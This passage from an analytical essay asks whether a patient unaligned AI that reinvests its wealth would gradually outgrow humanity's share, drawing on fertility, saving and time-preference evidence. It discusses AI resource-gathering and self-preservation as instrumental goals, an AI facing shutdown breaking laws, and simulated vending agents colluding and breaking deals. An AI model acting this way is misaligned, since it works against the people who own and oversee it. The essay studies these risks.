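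The dispute is about the size of the whole population, so it matters less for the question of shares than it seems. In the shrinking population that Arenberg and colleagues describe, the high-fertility type still ends up as about three-quarters of the total. A group can gain share while shrinking, as long as it shrinks more slowly than everyone else.

But departures limit how large the Amish share can become. American women now have about 1.6 children each, or 0.8 daughters. If the Amish kept 85% of their children and both groups' birth rates never changed, the Amish share would level off at about 78%, because people who left would keep replenishing the rest of the population.

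### How far does the comparison with AI go?

The Amish have grown about 84-fold since 1900 from a base too small to cause concern, and an AI's wealth could compound from a small base in the same way. The groups that lasted also resisted outside influence, and Kaufmann stressed that they "erect boundaries" against the society around them. Such boundaries can weaken. The proportion of Haredim who use the internet rose from 28% in 2008 to 69%, over roughly the period in which their fertility fell, though that does not prove a connection. An AI with stable goals would not need boundaries, because living among people would not tempt it to spend like them.

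The largest difference between AI systems and high-fertility groups is that AI systems can be copied exactly. Each Amish child grows up and decides whether to join the church, but a copy of an AI system starts with the same goals as the original, although a successor model may not. Fast copying does not by itself make an AI richer. Each copy needs chips and electricity, so the number of copies can grow only as fast as the AI's wealth allows, and that wealth grows at r minus c.

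People and AI systems also cannot switch groups, and only property can move between them. By contrast, a young Amish man can become an ordinary American, and an ordinary American could in principle become Amish.

If AI wealth did flow steadily to people, it would work like departures from the Amish and put a floor under humanity's share. Suppose that, in the standard case with a 5% return and people spending 3% of their wealth, 1% of the AI's wealth passes to human owners every year and they add it to their own. AI wealth then grows at 4%, and human wealth grows at 2% plus the transfers. The transfers matter more as the AI gets relatively richer, so humanity's share settles at one third. If the owners spend the payments immediately, the payments slow the decline without stopping it.

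An AI that kept everything would be like a church that no child ever left.

### Savers or large families?

Kaufmann's prediction is about population, and a group can grow in number without gaining wealth. In Cahaner and Malach's figures, the average Haredi has a net income of 4,027 shekels a month and spends 3,653, while other Jewish Israelis have 8,307 and spend 6,284. Haredim save about 9% of their income and the others about 24%. Haredim make up 18% of the two groups combined, but receive about 10% of the income and do about 4% of the saving. They are also less likely to have savings in the capital market (11% against 28%). These figures leave out changes in the value of homes and shares, but they suggest fairly clearly that the Haredi share of wealth lags behind their share of the population.

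Large families now have one economic advantage, that each child can earn a wage, and full automation would remove it. Trammell and Patel therefore reject Kaufmann's prediction for a fully automated world and expect rich savers to inherit it instead. A family's total wealth still grows at r minus c however many heirs it has, and c is likely to be higher when there are more heirs to feed.

They add that the result reverses if governments permanently cap income inequality, for instance by limiting the highest income to some multiple of the median. Large families would then gain even more reliably than they do now, because a cap would remove most of the disadvantage of having more children. Today, parents with more children leave each one a smaller inheritance and spend less on each one's education, which lowers the children's wages.

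A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the cap. Two groups start with equal numbers and equal wealth, nobody earns wages, and wealth returns 5% a year. One group has five children per couple and spends 4% of its wealth a year, while the other has two and spends 2%. Nobody changes group, and a generation lasts 30 years.

| Large families' share of | After 90 years | After 180 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
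| People | 94% | 99.6% |
| Income, with no cap | 15% | 3% |
| Income, if nobody may have more than ten times the median | 61% | 96% |

Neither result would do much to help humanity as a whole against a patient AI. Without redistribution, extra children add consumption but no capital, so a higher birth rate would probably speed up the loss of human wealth share. With a cap, the outcome would depend on whom the law counted. If it counted only people, an AI's excess income would go to them, and the number of people would matter again. If AI systems counted as persons, each with its own allowance, an AI could stay under the limit by dividing its wealth among a thousand copies of itself, multiplying faster than any Amish family could.

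## Would very rich people save nearly all of their income?

Most of the calculations so far assume that people spend 3% of their wealth a year. For a family with £1 million, that is £30,000. A family with £10 billion would have to spend £300 million every year, and might run out of things it wanted. If human wants have a limit, very rich people would need only a small fraction of their income to buy everything they wanted. They could reinvest the rest, as a patient AI would, and humanity's share of wealth would soon stop falling.

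This hopeful argument is partly right, but it holds only if people's wants run out in a particular way and they invest the money they no longer need.

### Keynes's satisfied people

*Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), by John Maynard Keynes, makes the best-known case that wants have a limit. Keynes expected living standards in advanced countries to rise between fourfold and eightfold within a century. He thought people might by then have satisfied their "absolute" needs, the ones they feel whatever their neighbours have. But he thought the need to feel superior to others might be insatiable, because the more everyone else has, the more it takes to stand out.

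Living standards in rich countries have risen about as much as Keynes forecast in 1930, and most households still spend most of what they earn. People a million times richer might behave differently, but any limit on absolute needs seems to be well above the level he had in mind.

The satisfied people Keynes imagined would not be good savers, either. He hoped that abundance would free them from the habit of accumulating. He called the love of money as a possession "a somewhat disgusting morbidity" and mocked the "purposive" man who always puts off enjoyment. But he thought it would still make sense to be purposive on behalf of other people.

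Limited wants therefore leave people with spare income but don't give them a reason to invest it. This is why Ramsey's thrifty families stop saving at Bliss. People whose capital already pays for everything they will ever want have no reason to care what happens to the surplus, so they might reinvest it, give it away or neglect it. The hopeful argument works only if they also have a goal that more wealth would keep advancing.

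### A ceiling on wants, or a falling value of more?

People often say that a billionaire would hardly notice another million. This could mean that the billionaire has reached a satiation level, beyond which more consumption adds nothing, or that their utility function has high curvature, so that more consumption always adds something, but less and less. These two possibilities have nearly opposite effects on saving.

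The table follows three owners who each start with 100 and earn 30% a year, compounded continuously. The AI spends nothing. The satiated owner spends a constant 16 a year and reinvests the rest. The third owner has a curvature θ of 2 and a time preference ρ of 2%, which the growth formulas imply means spending 16% of wealth every year.

| Year | AI's wealth | Satiated owner's wealth | Satiated owner spends | High-curvature owner's wealth | High-curvature owner spends |
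| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 16% | 100 | 16% |
| 10 | 2,010 | 990 | 1.6% | 406 | 16% |
| 20 | 40,300 | 18,900 | 0.08% | 1,640 | 16% |
| 30 | 810,000 | 378,000 | 0.004% | 6,670 | 16% |

The satiated owner's wealth drops to about 47% of the AI's and stays there. The high-curvature owner has less than 1% of the AI's wealth after 30 years, and that fraction halves about every four years.

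The high-curvature owner gets little from extra consumption now, but spends a lot because extra consumption will be worth even less to them later. If the owner saved one more pound for 30 years, it would grow to about £8,100. But by then the owner will be consuming 67 times as much as now, so each extra pound will be worth only about 1/4,450 of what it is worth to them today, and time preference cuts that almost in half. The £8,100 is therefore worth the same to the owner as spending the £1 now, and they gain nothing by saving more.

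The same result can be written as a saving rate, as Fagereng, Holm and colleagues (2021), in *Saving Behavior Across the Wealth Distribution*, do:

saving rate = (r − ρ) ÷ (θ × r)

The owner's wealth does not appear in the formula, so becoming richer does not by itself make anyone save a larger fraction of income. A higher return raises that fraction, up to a limit that depends on θ. An owner with θ = 2 and ρ = 2% saves 30% of income at a return of 5% and 47% at a return of 30%, and never reaches 50% however high the return goes. *Do the Rich Save More?* (Dynan, Skinner and Zeldes, 2004) describes θ = 3 as consistent with earlier studies, and at that value the limit is one third. With θ = 1 and the same ρ, an owner saves 93% at a return of 30%.

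In this standard model, people would save nearly all of their income only if returns were high and the curvature of their utility (θ) was about 1 or lower. Nobody has measured θ for people thousands of times richer than today's rich. If it rises steeply at some level of consumption, such people would behave like the satiated owner, provided they had some reason to invest what they didn't consume.

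### How much do the rich save now?

Keynes estimated that British owners of foreign investments earned about 6.5% a year, spent half of it and reinvested the other half. By his reckoning, this had turned £40,000 of Francis Drake's plunder from 1580 into some £4 billion by 1930. Over those 350 years, an owner who reinvested the whole 6.5% would have ended up with about 50,000 times as much as one who reinvested half, if any economy could have kept paying that return on such a sum.

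Modern data also suggest that the richest save about half their income, at least if rising asset prices count as saving. Dynan and colleagues looked at American households aged 30 to 59 between 1983 and 1989, and counted any rise in wealth as saving, including the rising value of homes and shares. Among the poorest fifth by income, the typical household saved 1% of its income. This rose to 24% for the top fifth, 37% for the top 5% and 51% for the top 1%, though the last figure came from only 86 households. In a second survey, the top fifth saved 19% when gains in asset prices were counted and 14% when they were not.

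Norwegian tax records show a starker contrast. Fagereng and colleagues followed the whole population from 2005 to 2015. Excluding capital gains, the typical saving rate among households with positive wealth was about 7% of income at every level of wealth. Including capital gains, it rose to about 50% for the richest 1%. Like everyone else, the rich spent most of their other income, but they kept assets that were rising in value, which Fagereng and colleagues call "saving by holding".

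The same person can have a low or a high saving rate, depending on whether capital gains count as income. Suppose someone lives entirely off shares that pay a 3% dividend and rise in price by 2% a year. If they spend 93% of the dividend and never sell a share, their saving rate is 7% without the gains and 44% with them. Either way, they spend about 2.8% of their wealth a year, close to the 3% in the standard case.

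Rich people might sell more of their assets in an AI boom than they did in the period Fagereng and colleagues studied. Fagereng and colleagues think asset prices rose in that period mostly because returns were falling, while the income from the assets did not grow, so owners had little reason to sell. If prices rose because future dividends were going to be much larger, as they might under automation, then in theory owners should sell some assets and spend the proceeds, and wealthier owners would save a smaller fraction of their income, excluding capital gains, than less wealthy ones. But if owners kept their assets out of inertia, which Fagereng and colleagues also consider, they might do the same in a boom.

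Llanes, Thompson and Volz (2025), in *Do the Rich Really Save More?*, reached a different answer for the United States. They compared the 2022 wealth of households aged 48 to 62, including pensions, with those households' total earnings over their working lives. The ratio of wealth to earnings was about 0.25 for the bottom 60% of earners and 1.01 for the top 2%. The gap narrowed to about 0.20 versus 0.71 when they excluded gains on unsold assets.

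Much of the disagreement comes from whom each study counts as rich. Llanes and colleagues rank households by lifetime earnings, which picks out people while they are becoming rich. Ranking by wealth also picks out retirees and young heirs, who tend to save less. Among Norwegians aged 30 to 59, the wealthiest did save more, even when capital gains are excluded. That makes the American result convincing for today's high earners. After full automation, though, nobody would become rich by earning, so the rich would all be like retirees and heirs. The Norwegian ranking by wealth is probably the better guide to that case.

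It is also unclear how much saving rates differ between richer and poorer people. *Saving Rate Heterogeneity across the Wealth Distribution in the United States* (Van Langenhove, 2026) argues that the usual American method exaggerates the differences because it tracks wealth groups and ignores people who move between them. By contrast, *The Saving Glut of the Rich* (Mian, Straub and Sufi, 2020) finds that saving by the top 1% has risen sharply since the 1980s.

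The American saving rate did not rise over a century in which incomes grew enormously, as Dynan and colleagues point out, and this is the most serious problem for the hopeful argument. If people saved more simply because they were richer in absolute terms, the rate should have risen. The rich may instead save more because they are richer than others, in which case making everybody rich together would not make everybody save more.

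### Why do they keep saving?

Greater patience alone does not explain well why the rich save more. If it were the only reason, they would spend their extra savings in old age. In a simple calculation by Dynan and colleagues, patient high earners save 12.5% of their income while working and spend 16% more than their income in retirement. Less patient low earners save 5.4% and later spend 8% more than their income. In the data, however, older households of all kinds ran down their wealth very little.

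A wish to leave money to children fits better. When Dynan and colleagues added it to the calculation, high earners saved 17.2% of their income while working and spent only 2.9% more than their income in retirement. The motive affected only the high earners, because they expected their children to earn less than they had. Fear of large medical bills also discourages old people from spending. Shirazian (2025), in *Marginal Utility Shocks and the Precautionary Saving Puzzle*, adds that not knowing how long they will live can keep even wealthy people saving.

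Carroll (2000), in *Why Do the Rich Save So Much?*, argues that plans for future consumption, whether their own or their heirs', do not fully explain why the very richest people save so much. The simplest explanation he found is that they value wealth for its own sake, or for the power and status it brings while unspent.

Full automation would probably affect these motives differently. Children without wages would depend entirely on inheritance, which gives parents a stronger reason to save, but a large enough fortune would make the children safe. A large enough fortune would also cover medical bills. But power depends on how much an owner has compared with others, so an owner who saves for power would have reason to worry about a rising AI share. These owners are the most likely to keep pace with a patient AI, though other people may not want them to represent humanity.

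### What could absorb unlimited wealth?

People can compete for status without limit. If two families compete to give the grander party, both can double their spending every year without either getting ahead. But people can also compete to own the largest fortune, which makes them save. Whether the desire for status speeds up or slows down the loss of humanity's share of wealth therefore depends on whether people admire lavish spending or large fortunes.

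Scarce land complicates the idea of a fixed satiation level. Someone may want only one house by the sea, but land prices can rise as fast as the world's wealth, as in the first worked example. The rent on the house may rise with them, so spending could keep growing even though the person never wants a second house. Buying the house does not count as consumption, because the buyer still owns an asset, but paying rent does, and it permanently drains humanity's wealth if the landlord is an AI.

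At a return of 5%, paying somebody £1 a year for 50 years takes £18.40 today, and paying it forever takes £20. So long as returns last, funding an endless life costs only about 9% more than funding 50 years. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from a research organisation that studies the long-term effects of AI, describes some costlier wishes. People might want 2,000 blissful copies of themselves twice as much as 1,000, or collect galaxies just to own them. A second copy costs as much as the first, so such wants would never be fully satisfied.

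Technology also creates wants that nobody had before, as Trammell's story of the Mongolian economist illustrated. This may be why saving did not rise over the last century. Technology could keep creating new wants for a long time, but it is hard to say whether it would do so for people a million times richer.

### The want that fills up last

Most people want things for themselves and also care, at least a little, about other people or a cause. Forethought explains why great wealth might lead them to put more of their money towards others. People can usually satisfy their wants for themselves quickly, but their wants for the wider world are satisfied slowly, because there is always another person to help. As people get richer, more of each extra pound goes to the wider world, so even a weak moral concern could end up determining how they use nearly all of their money.

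Suppose someone's utility has a curvature of 2 for their own consumption and 1 for spending on a moral project, and they divide their money so that they value the last pound spent on each equally. With a budget of 100, they spend 99 on themselves and 1 on the project. If the budget grows a thousandfold, the project gets 73% of it, and if it grows a millionfold, the project gets 99%.

Someone who spends almost everything on a project with θ = 1 also saves as if their own θ were 1, spending only about a fraction ρ of their wealth each year, whatever the return. This is the strongest version of the hopeful argument because it supplies the missing reason to invest. But the same reason applies to any desire that is satisfied slowly as spending rises, including selfish ones such as wanting to own galaxies, and would lead to as much saving as altruism does.

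A moral project can also use up wealth immediately. Buying machine-made food, medicine and houses for the poor reduces humanity's wealth just as buying a yacht does. Whether altruists save depends on whether they think their project can wait. Forethought expects people with impartial concerns to save more, because they can eventually help more people that way, but warns that somebody may settle how to use the world's resources before the savers' share of wealth has grown much.

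There is little sign of the shift so far. Forethought puts billionaires' total wealth at about $16 trillion. A 5% return on that would be $800 billion a year, and billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that return. This is weak evidence that wealth makes people generous. The gifts amount to only 0.3% of billionaires' wealth a year, so they are not evidence against saving. If billionaires also consume little, they are already reinvesting most of their returns, whatever their reasons.

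### Saving to win control of AI labour

People might start saving heavily before they are rich if they thought wealth would soon decide who controls AI. Maresca (2025) models this in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*. In the model, households do not know when AI will arrive. When it does, it replaces all human workers, and their wages go to whoever controls the AI systems that do their jobs. Each household gets control of AI labour in proportion to its wealth when AI arrives. Productivity growth jumps from 1.8% a year to 30%.

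In this contest, households begin by saving about 80% of output. Interest rates on one-year loans rise to between 10% and 16%, depending on how soon people expect AI, because lenders have to be compensated for giving up a chance to get ahead. Without the contest, the rate is 3%, and households run down their capital for the first 5 to 12 years because, like the high-curvature owner, they expect to be much richer soon.

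All the households in the model are identical, so they all save more and none gets ahead of the others. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each person's best choice leaves everyone worse off. He calls the saving rates extreme and expects real behaviour to be milder. His dates for AI come from forecasters who follow the field closely, and most households probably do not share their expectations.

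Critics object that the saving is useful because it pays for data centres and chips, which could bring AI sooner and make more of it, to everyone's benefit. The model excludes this by fixing the arrival dates in advance and holding the total amount of AI labour constant, simplifications that Maresca acknowledges. They matter a good deal for whether the contest is harmful, but less for whether it would make people save.

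A contest like this would help protect humanity's share of wealth even if the critics were wrong. If an unaligned AI were one of the contestants, extra saving by people wouldn't change their positions relative to one another, but it would protect their combined position against the AI. But the contest ends on the day AI arrives, because wealth buys no further control after that. The model's numbers imply that households would then save only about a third of output, and an AI that reinvested everything would start to gain on them.

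## Would unaligned AI really save more than people do?

Most of the calculations so far assume that the unaligned AI spends nothing. If it spent 3% of its wealth a year, as people do in the standard case, and earned the same return, humanity's share would not change. No one has yet observed an AI managing its own wealth, so the case for AI patience rests mostly on reasoning about goals, and the evidence from current systems is indirect.

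### Reasons to reinvest everything

Suppose an AI wants as many telescopes to exist as possible and does not mind when. If it earns 5% a year, compounded continuously, and reinvests for a century before building any, it can build about 148 times as many as it could today. The same reasoning applies to any goal that has no deadline and is easier to achieve with more resources. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2014) generalised this reasoning. In *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents (AIAs)*, the economist Anton Korinek (2019) restates their claim that a sufficiently intelligent system, whatever its final goal, will try to preserve itself, improve itself and gather resources without limit, because all three help with the goal.

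An AI also lacks several of the reasons people have to spend. It doesn't have to buy food, enjoy its money before it grows old, or worry that heirs will waste its fortune. If even a few systems reinvested everything, they would eventually own most AI wealth, because their wealth would grow faster than that of systems that spent some of theirs.

The argument that AIs would be patient applies only to AIs with goals about the far future. An AI whose goal is to finish a report by Friday might want more computing power before then, but it has no reason to compound its wealth afterwards, however intelligent it is. Whether training will produce AIs with goals about the far future is an open question.

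### What could make an AI spend

Some unwanted AI goals are short-term. *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, discusses an AI that mostly wants to help but also wants to score well on whatever task it has, a case Redwood considers somewhat similar to the current situation. Developers could give such an AI its high score. It would not compete with human savers, because it wants its reward now. However, Redwood warns that satisfying such desires could sometimes leave more ambitious misaligned goals in control of the AI's behaviour. Those are the goals most likely to make an AI save.

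Running costs are a more obvious drain, but they matter mainly to poor AIs. Suppose a system needs £10,000 a year of chips and electricity. If it owns £100,000, earns 5% and has no other income, it runs out of money in about 14 years. If it owns £1 billion, the same costs are 0.001% of its wealth. Running costs would slow a rich AI's saving only if they grew with its wealth, for example because it valued thinking for its own sake and kept buying computing power that earned nothing. That spending would be consumption, like that of a person who spends more as their income grows.

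An AI may also save less because it risks being shut down or replaced. As with the AI lineages described earlier, the chance that a successor with different goals will take over works like a time preference. If an AI with a curvature of 1 and no other time preference puts that chance at 30% a year, it should spend about 36% of its wealth a year, twelve times the rate at which people spend in the standard case. But this effect depends on what happens to the wealth, so an AI that expects to be switched off next year could still save everything if its successors share its goals or a company's charter keeps the money serving them.

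An AI that expected to lose its wealth would have a reason to take large risks or break the law while it still could, rather than just spend the wealth. If it did, it would end the peaceful conditions that the erosion argument assumes.

### Korinek's machines

Economists normally count what people use up as consumption and what machines use up as investment, but Korinek's model treats the two alike. "Humans consume food and machines absorb electricity," he says in the Darden School of Business's *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, "but the basic economic function is the same."

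In the version he presented as *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus* (Korinek, 2018), people and machines both absorb resources, supply labour, and multiply or dwindle according to how much each unit absorbs. Each has a subsistence level at which its numbers stay constant. In his simplest example, they produce a single good:

output = T^α × (A_h × L_h + A_m × L_m)^(1 − α)

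T is a resource in fixed supply, such as land or energy, and α is the share of output that goes to its owners. L_h and L_m are the amounts of human and machine labour, and A_h and A_m are their productivities.

At first, machines compete with people for the fixed resource, so each one reduces the number of people the economy can support. Once machines are productive enough, their extra output lets the economy support more people. If α is one third, this happens when a machine produces more than 1.5 times as much as a person for each unit of upkeep. An economy run for people's benefit should keep machines only above that threshold.

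Once machines are that productive, the division of output depends on who owns the fixed resource. If people own all of it, machines earn only their upkeep, and people receive their own wages plus all the rent. Korinek describes such machines, which could be legally free, as "emancipated but broke". If machines own some of the land or energy, they collect rent and can multiply at people's expense. *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018) lists ways they could gain ownership without force, including starting with some property, being more productive and having "greater patience".

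That is where the erosion argument fits into his model, but the model does not show that AI would be patient. Korinek describes each type as if it maximised its own growth, and anything that does so reinvests by definition. His result is about what follows. If machine productivity keeps rising, human wages and human numbers both fall towards zero, unless one of three conditions holds:

- machines own none of the fixed resource
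- machines have no use for the fixed resources that people's consumption requires
- human labour remains essential for something that machines need

The prediction about wages is more convincing than the one about population. The model assumes that population grows with income, but birth rates in rich countries have fallen as incomes rose.

Korinek also split American spending in 2018 between people and machines. Household consumption made up 68%, and investment, which he treats as the machines' part, made up 18%. He thinks 18% is much too low because firms count most of what AI uses as an ordinary business expense. But people own those machines, so the figures measure how much machines use, not how much wealth AI controls.

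### Asking language models to wait

Researchers have started to measure time preference in language models by offering them choices between money now and more money later, as psychologists do with people. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) had models choose between $1,000 now and a different sum after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the future sum that the model valued the same as $1,000 today. They then checked whether the results fitted an exponential curve, where the monthly discount rate stays constant, or a hyperbolic one, where it starts high and falls as the delay grows.

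The hyperbolic curve closely fitted the answers of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and it generally fitted larger models better than smaller ones. Mazeika and colleagues left models with inconsistent answers out of the main analysis. They concluded that the larger models give considerable weight to the future.

The discount curve doesn't fully support the conclusion. If a hyperbolic owner and an exponential owner both value a sum due in one year at 45% of the same sum today, the hyperbolic owner values a sum due in five years at 14% and the exponential owner at 2%. The hyperbolic owner cares more about the distant future, but both are extremely impatient about the first year. Hyperbolic owners also tend to plan to start saving next year, then prefer to spend when next year comes. An AI that discounted this way could keep planning to save for centuries without ever starting.

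In *EconEvals* (2025), researchers asked 16 models to choose on behalf of a user between $100 now and a larger sum after one month, six months, one year or five years. They repeated each question 20 times, swapped the order of the options in half the repeats, and worked out the annual interest rate that best explained each model's choices. The table shows eight of the 16. Consistency measures how closely a model's choices matched a single rate, with 1 as a perfect match.

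| Model | Implied interest rate | Sum in five years worth $100 now | Consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 mini | 3.8% | $121 | 0.95 |
| GPT-5 | 4.9% | $128 | 0.98 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 5.3% | $130 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.4% | $131 | 0.95 |
| Grok 3 Beta | 5.9% | $134 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 6.7% | $140 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11.3% | $176 | 0.84 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4% | $177 | 0.80 |

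Newer models were more consistent but not always more patient, since the rate for Google's Gemini doubled from one version to the next. Adding a user's name to the question barely changed the answers.

These rates probably reveal little about patience. Someone who can put money in a bank or a fund should take the later sum only if it is more than the earlier sum would grow to by then, however patient they are. Fourteen of the 16 rates were between 3.8% and 7.5%, which is about what ordinary investments return, so the models may have been giving standard financial advice. They were also choosing for a user, not for themselves.

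*Sparks of Rationality* (2026), which varied both the sums and the delays, found much less consistency. A sensible chooser should be more willing to wait when the reward for waiting is larger and less willing when the delay is longer. Most models did not follow this pattern, including several that reason at length before answering. The two sets of results need not conflict, since *EconEvals* always set the immediate sum at $100 and used only four delays, which may be an easier test. But together they make it hard to attribute a single time preference to a language model. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) recommends checking that a model's discounting is stable across contexts before comparing it with people's, and notes that the curves used for humans may not suit AI at all.

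### Playing a patient character

Context can greatly affect how patient a model's choices are. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, gave 12 models a list of choices between small sums a few weeks apart and recorded where each one switched to the later sum. In some runs they first told the model to play a part, such as a finance minister, a person living through a disaster, or an AI, and in others they told it to be "future-oriented" or "present-oriented".

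Two reasoning models, DeepSeek-reasoner and Grok-3 mini, followed these cues closely. They waited when playing finance ministers, took the money early in a disaster, and tended to wait when playing an AI. Most of the others responded weakly. Grok-3 and Google's Gemma gave the same answer every time, while GPT-4o and a small Llama model gave such scattered answers that Mazyaki and colleagues compared them to random number generators. GPT-4o even became less patient when told to think of the future.

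When playing the AI character, the models were probably portraying the kind of AI that people write about, which calculates coldly and is never in a hurry, so the result is weak evidence that AI is naturally patient. The test also could not have detected extreme patience. Even its most patient score meant discounting a sum by 5% for a wait of a few weeks, whereas an owner who discounts by 2% a year would barely discount it at all.

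Training data may explain the rest. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' values become more alike as the models get larger, and suspect this is because developers train them on much the same text. That text contains many descriptions of how people choose between money now and money later, including the experiments on such choices. A model that discounts hyperbolically, as people tend to, may just be repeating human habits. If so, its successors might be as impatient as people are, which would help protect humanity's share. But developers train models further after they have learned from human text, and rewarding long-term planning at that stage could replace the human pattern.

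Developers may also be able to change an AI's patience directly. In *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026), researchers compared the internal activity of an open model from Alibaba when it gave short-term and long-term answers, then used the difference to steer it toward one or the other. They report that the steering also affected the model's advice about money, although they had not used financial questions to find the difference. If this works reliably, developers could reduce patience in an AI they did not trust, or increase it in one that manages people's savings.

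### What AI shopkeepers do with their money

Tests in which AI agents run a business come closer to real saving, but they do not measure it either. Epoch AI's page *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test, designed by the company Andon Labs, in which each model runs a simulated vending machine for a year. Its score is the money it holds at the end, averaged over five runs. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary on another website, agents start with $500 and pay $2 a day plus $100 for every million tokens (fragments of words) they write, and a run takes 60 to 100 million tokens. If the price and token count are right, the tokens for a simulated year cost $6,000 to $10,000, so running costs could use up most of what an AI of modest means earns.

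*AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, 2026) describes a competitive version in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran rival machines for a simulated year. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to the others and soon sold below it.

The agents kept their money because they were told to make a profit and had nothing to buy for themselves. Their task also had a fixed length of one year, so a good agent should stop restocking shortly before the end. Making a profit under these conditions takes business skill, which could raise an AI's return, but it is not evidence about whether an AI would save for its own purposes.

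The early real-world version went worse. In mid-2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude run a small office shop in San Francisco, in an experiment called Project Vend. The shop lost money at first through a discount scheme and other errors, according to IntuitionLabs. An AI owner that gave customers unnecessary discounts would be passing wealth back to people, much as if it were spending.

### AI that saves for people

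An AI that can be patient for itself can also be patient for someone else. *EconEvals* also tested this, by telling 15 of the models which interest rate the user wanted them to apply, and their choices matched the instruction 94% to 100% of the time. The questions were simple and had clear right answers, but the results suggest that an owner who wants patient management can get it by asking.

How far humanity's share of wealth falls depends heavily on how people word their instructions to AI managers. Suppose everybody has an AI manager that earns 5% a year, while an unaligned AI starts with 1% of all wealth and spends nothing. If people tell their managers to pay out 3% of the fund every year, humanity's share falls to half in 153 years. If they ask instead for 3% of the starting fund every year, adjusted for inflation, their share falls only to about 97.5% and stays there. Both instructions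 give the same payout in the first year, but by year 50 someone who started with £100,000 would receive £3,000 a year under the second instruction, compared with about £8,200 under the first.

People may not want to give that up, and a loyal AI would have to let them spend. Wei Dai, a regular contributor to these debates, raised this problem in the comments on Christiano's essay *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He argued that an AI which respects its user's mistakes will do much worse than one that correctly understands the user's goals and plans for those goals over the long term, especially if unaligned AIs are around to exploit the mistakes. Christiano replied that the user would not be dictating business decisions, but would give an instruction more like "Make me money, and then make sure that I remain in control".

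That answers the worry about investing, because the AI can choose investments as well as any rival, but not the worry about spending, because an owner who remains in control can still withdraw 3% a year. An AI could warn its owner about the long-run cost, but if it refused to pay out, it would no longer be doing what its owner wanted. Christiano was more worried that people would hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed a good idea at the time.

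Many owners will give no instruction about patience, so the model's default advice will matter. The default rates in *EconEvals* ranged from 3.8% to 11.4%. Suppose two equally wealthy households with a curvature of 1 earned the same return, but one's AI manager used 3.8% as its rate of time preference and the other's used 11.4%. After 30 years, the first household would have about ten times as much wealth as the second.

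## How much of its share would humanity lose before growth reaches physical limits?

In his essay on strategy-stealing, Christiano lists eleven ways the argument could fail. The last is that people want other things besides influence over the distant future. In his example, an unaligned AI with 1% of the world's resources puts all of them towards the future, while people put in only a tenth of theirs. People then contribute 9.9% of the world's resources and the AI 1%, so the AI ends up with about 9% of the influence, which he rounds to 10%.

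He expected this loss to happen only once. After people set aside what they wanted for the present, the rest of their resources would grow as fast as the AI's, and the shares would stop changing. He thought a majority might even recover some of the loss, for example by taxing savers. He saw other advantages for an owner that cares only about the future, such as expanding more ruthlessly or accepting hardship to defend itself. He guessed these would be small, but was not confident.

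Wei Dai called the argument "too glib". He argued that people might, after careful thought, wish they had given the future much more weight, and by then even a single loss could have deprived them of much of the universe's potential value. He also doubted that the loss would happen only once, because people's values may be inconsistent over time. Christiano replied that he too worried about people not understanding or not caring about the long-term future.

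### When does the loss happen only once?

A one-off loss of share happens once and then stops, while a compounding loss continues every year at a steady relative rate. Which one people suffer depends on the present value of their spending, meaning the sum they would have to invest today to pay for all of it. If a plan costs C in its first year, and the cost grows by g every year forever, then

present value = C ÷ (r − g)

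as long as g is below the return, r.

Suppose the return is 5%, the AI spends nothing, and people start with 99% of all wealth and spend 3% of theirs in the first year. They could put the present value of their spending plan into one account and leave the rest untouched, growing at 5% like the AI's wealth. Their long-run share depends only on the untouched part, because the spending account grows more slowly.

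| Spending grows each year by | Present value, as a fraction of people's wealth | Human share in the long run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 60% | 97.5% |
| 1% | 75% | 96% |
| 1.9% | 97% | 76% |
| 2% | 100% | 0% |

The last row describes somebody who spends 3% of their wealth every year. Their wealth and spending both grow at 5% − 3% = 2%, and paying for that spending forever takes everything they have. The same is true of any constant fraction c, because wealth then grows at r − c and the formula gives c × wealth ÷ c, which is the whole fortune. Even an owner who spends 0.1% of their wealth every year has committed all of it to consumption, though an AI that started with 1% would need about 4,600 years to catch up.

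Christiano is therefore right about people who divide their wealth once and never touch the part they saved. They can even let their spending grow forever, so long as it grows more slowly than their wealth would if they spent 3% of it every year.

Dai is right that a loss can be large even if it happens only once, at the start. If people put a tenth of their wealth towards the future, they keep 91% of the influence. If they put in a hundredth, they keep half, and if they put in a thousandth, they keep 9%.

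His point about inconsistency also matters, because people may later spend what was saved. Suppose each generation consumes nine-tenths of what it inherits and invests the rest for the next. The ratio of human to AI wealth falls from 99 to 9.9 after the first generation, to about 1 after the second and to about 0.1 after the third, which leaves people with 9% of the total. This happens even though nobody spends a constant fraction of wealth each year and each generation believes it is making a one-time sacrifice of share.

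### Forty-three doublings

A compounding loss would eliminate humanity's share only if it continued for long enough, and growth may stop first. Energy gives a rough idea of how much room for growth is left. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10^26 watts and people use about 2 × 10^13, so an economy that used all of the Sun's output would use roughly 10^13 times as much energy as today's. Wealth might grow by more than that, since better machines get more out of each unit of energy, but 10^13 is a reasonable starting figure.

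Let the AI's wealth grow 10^13 times while it spends nothing, and let people spend a fraction x of their income. Human wealth then grows at (1 − x) times the AI's rate, so it grows by a factor of (10^13)^(1 − x). Dividing one by the other gives

final ratio = starting ratio × (10^13)^(−x)

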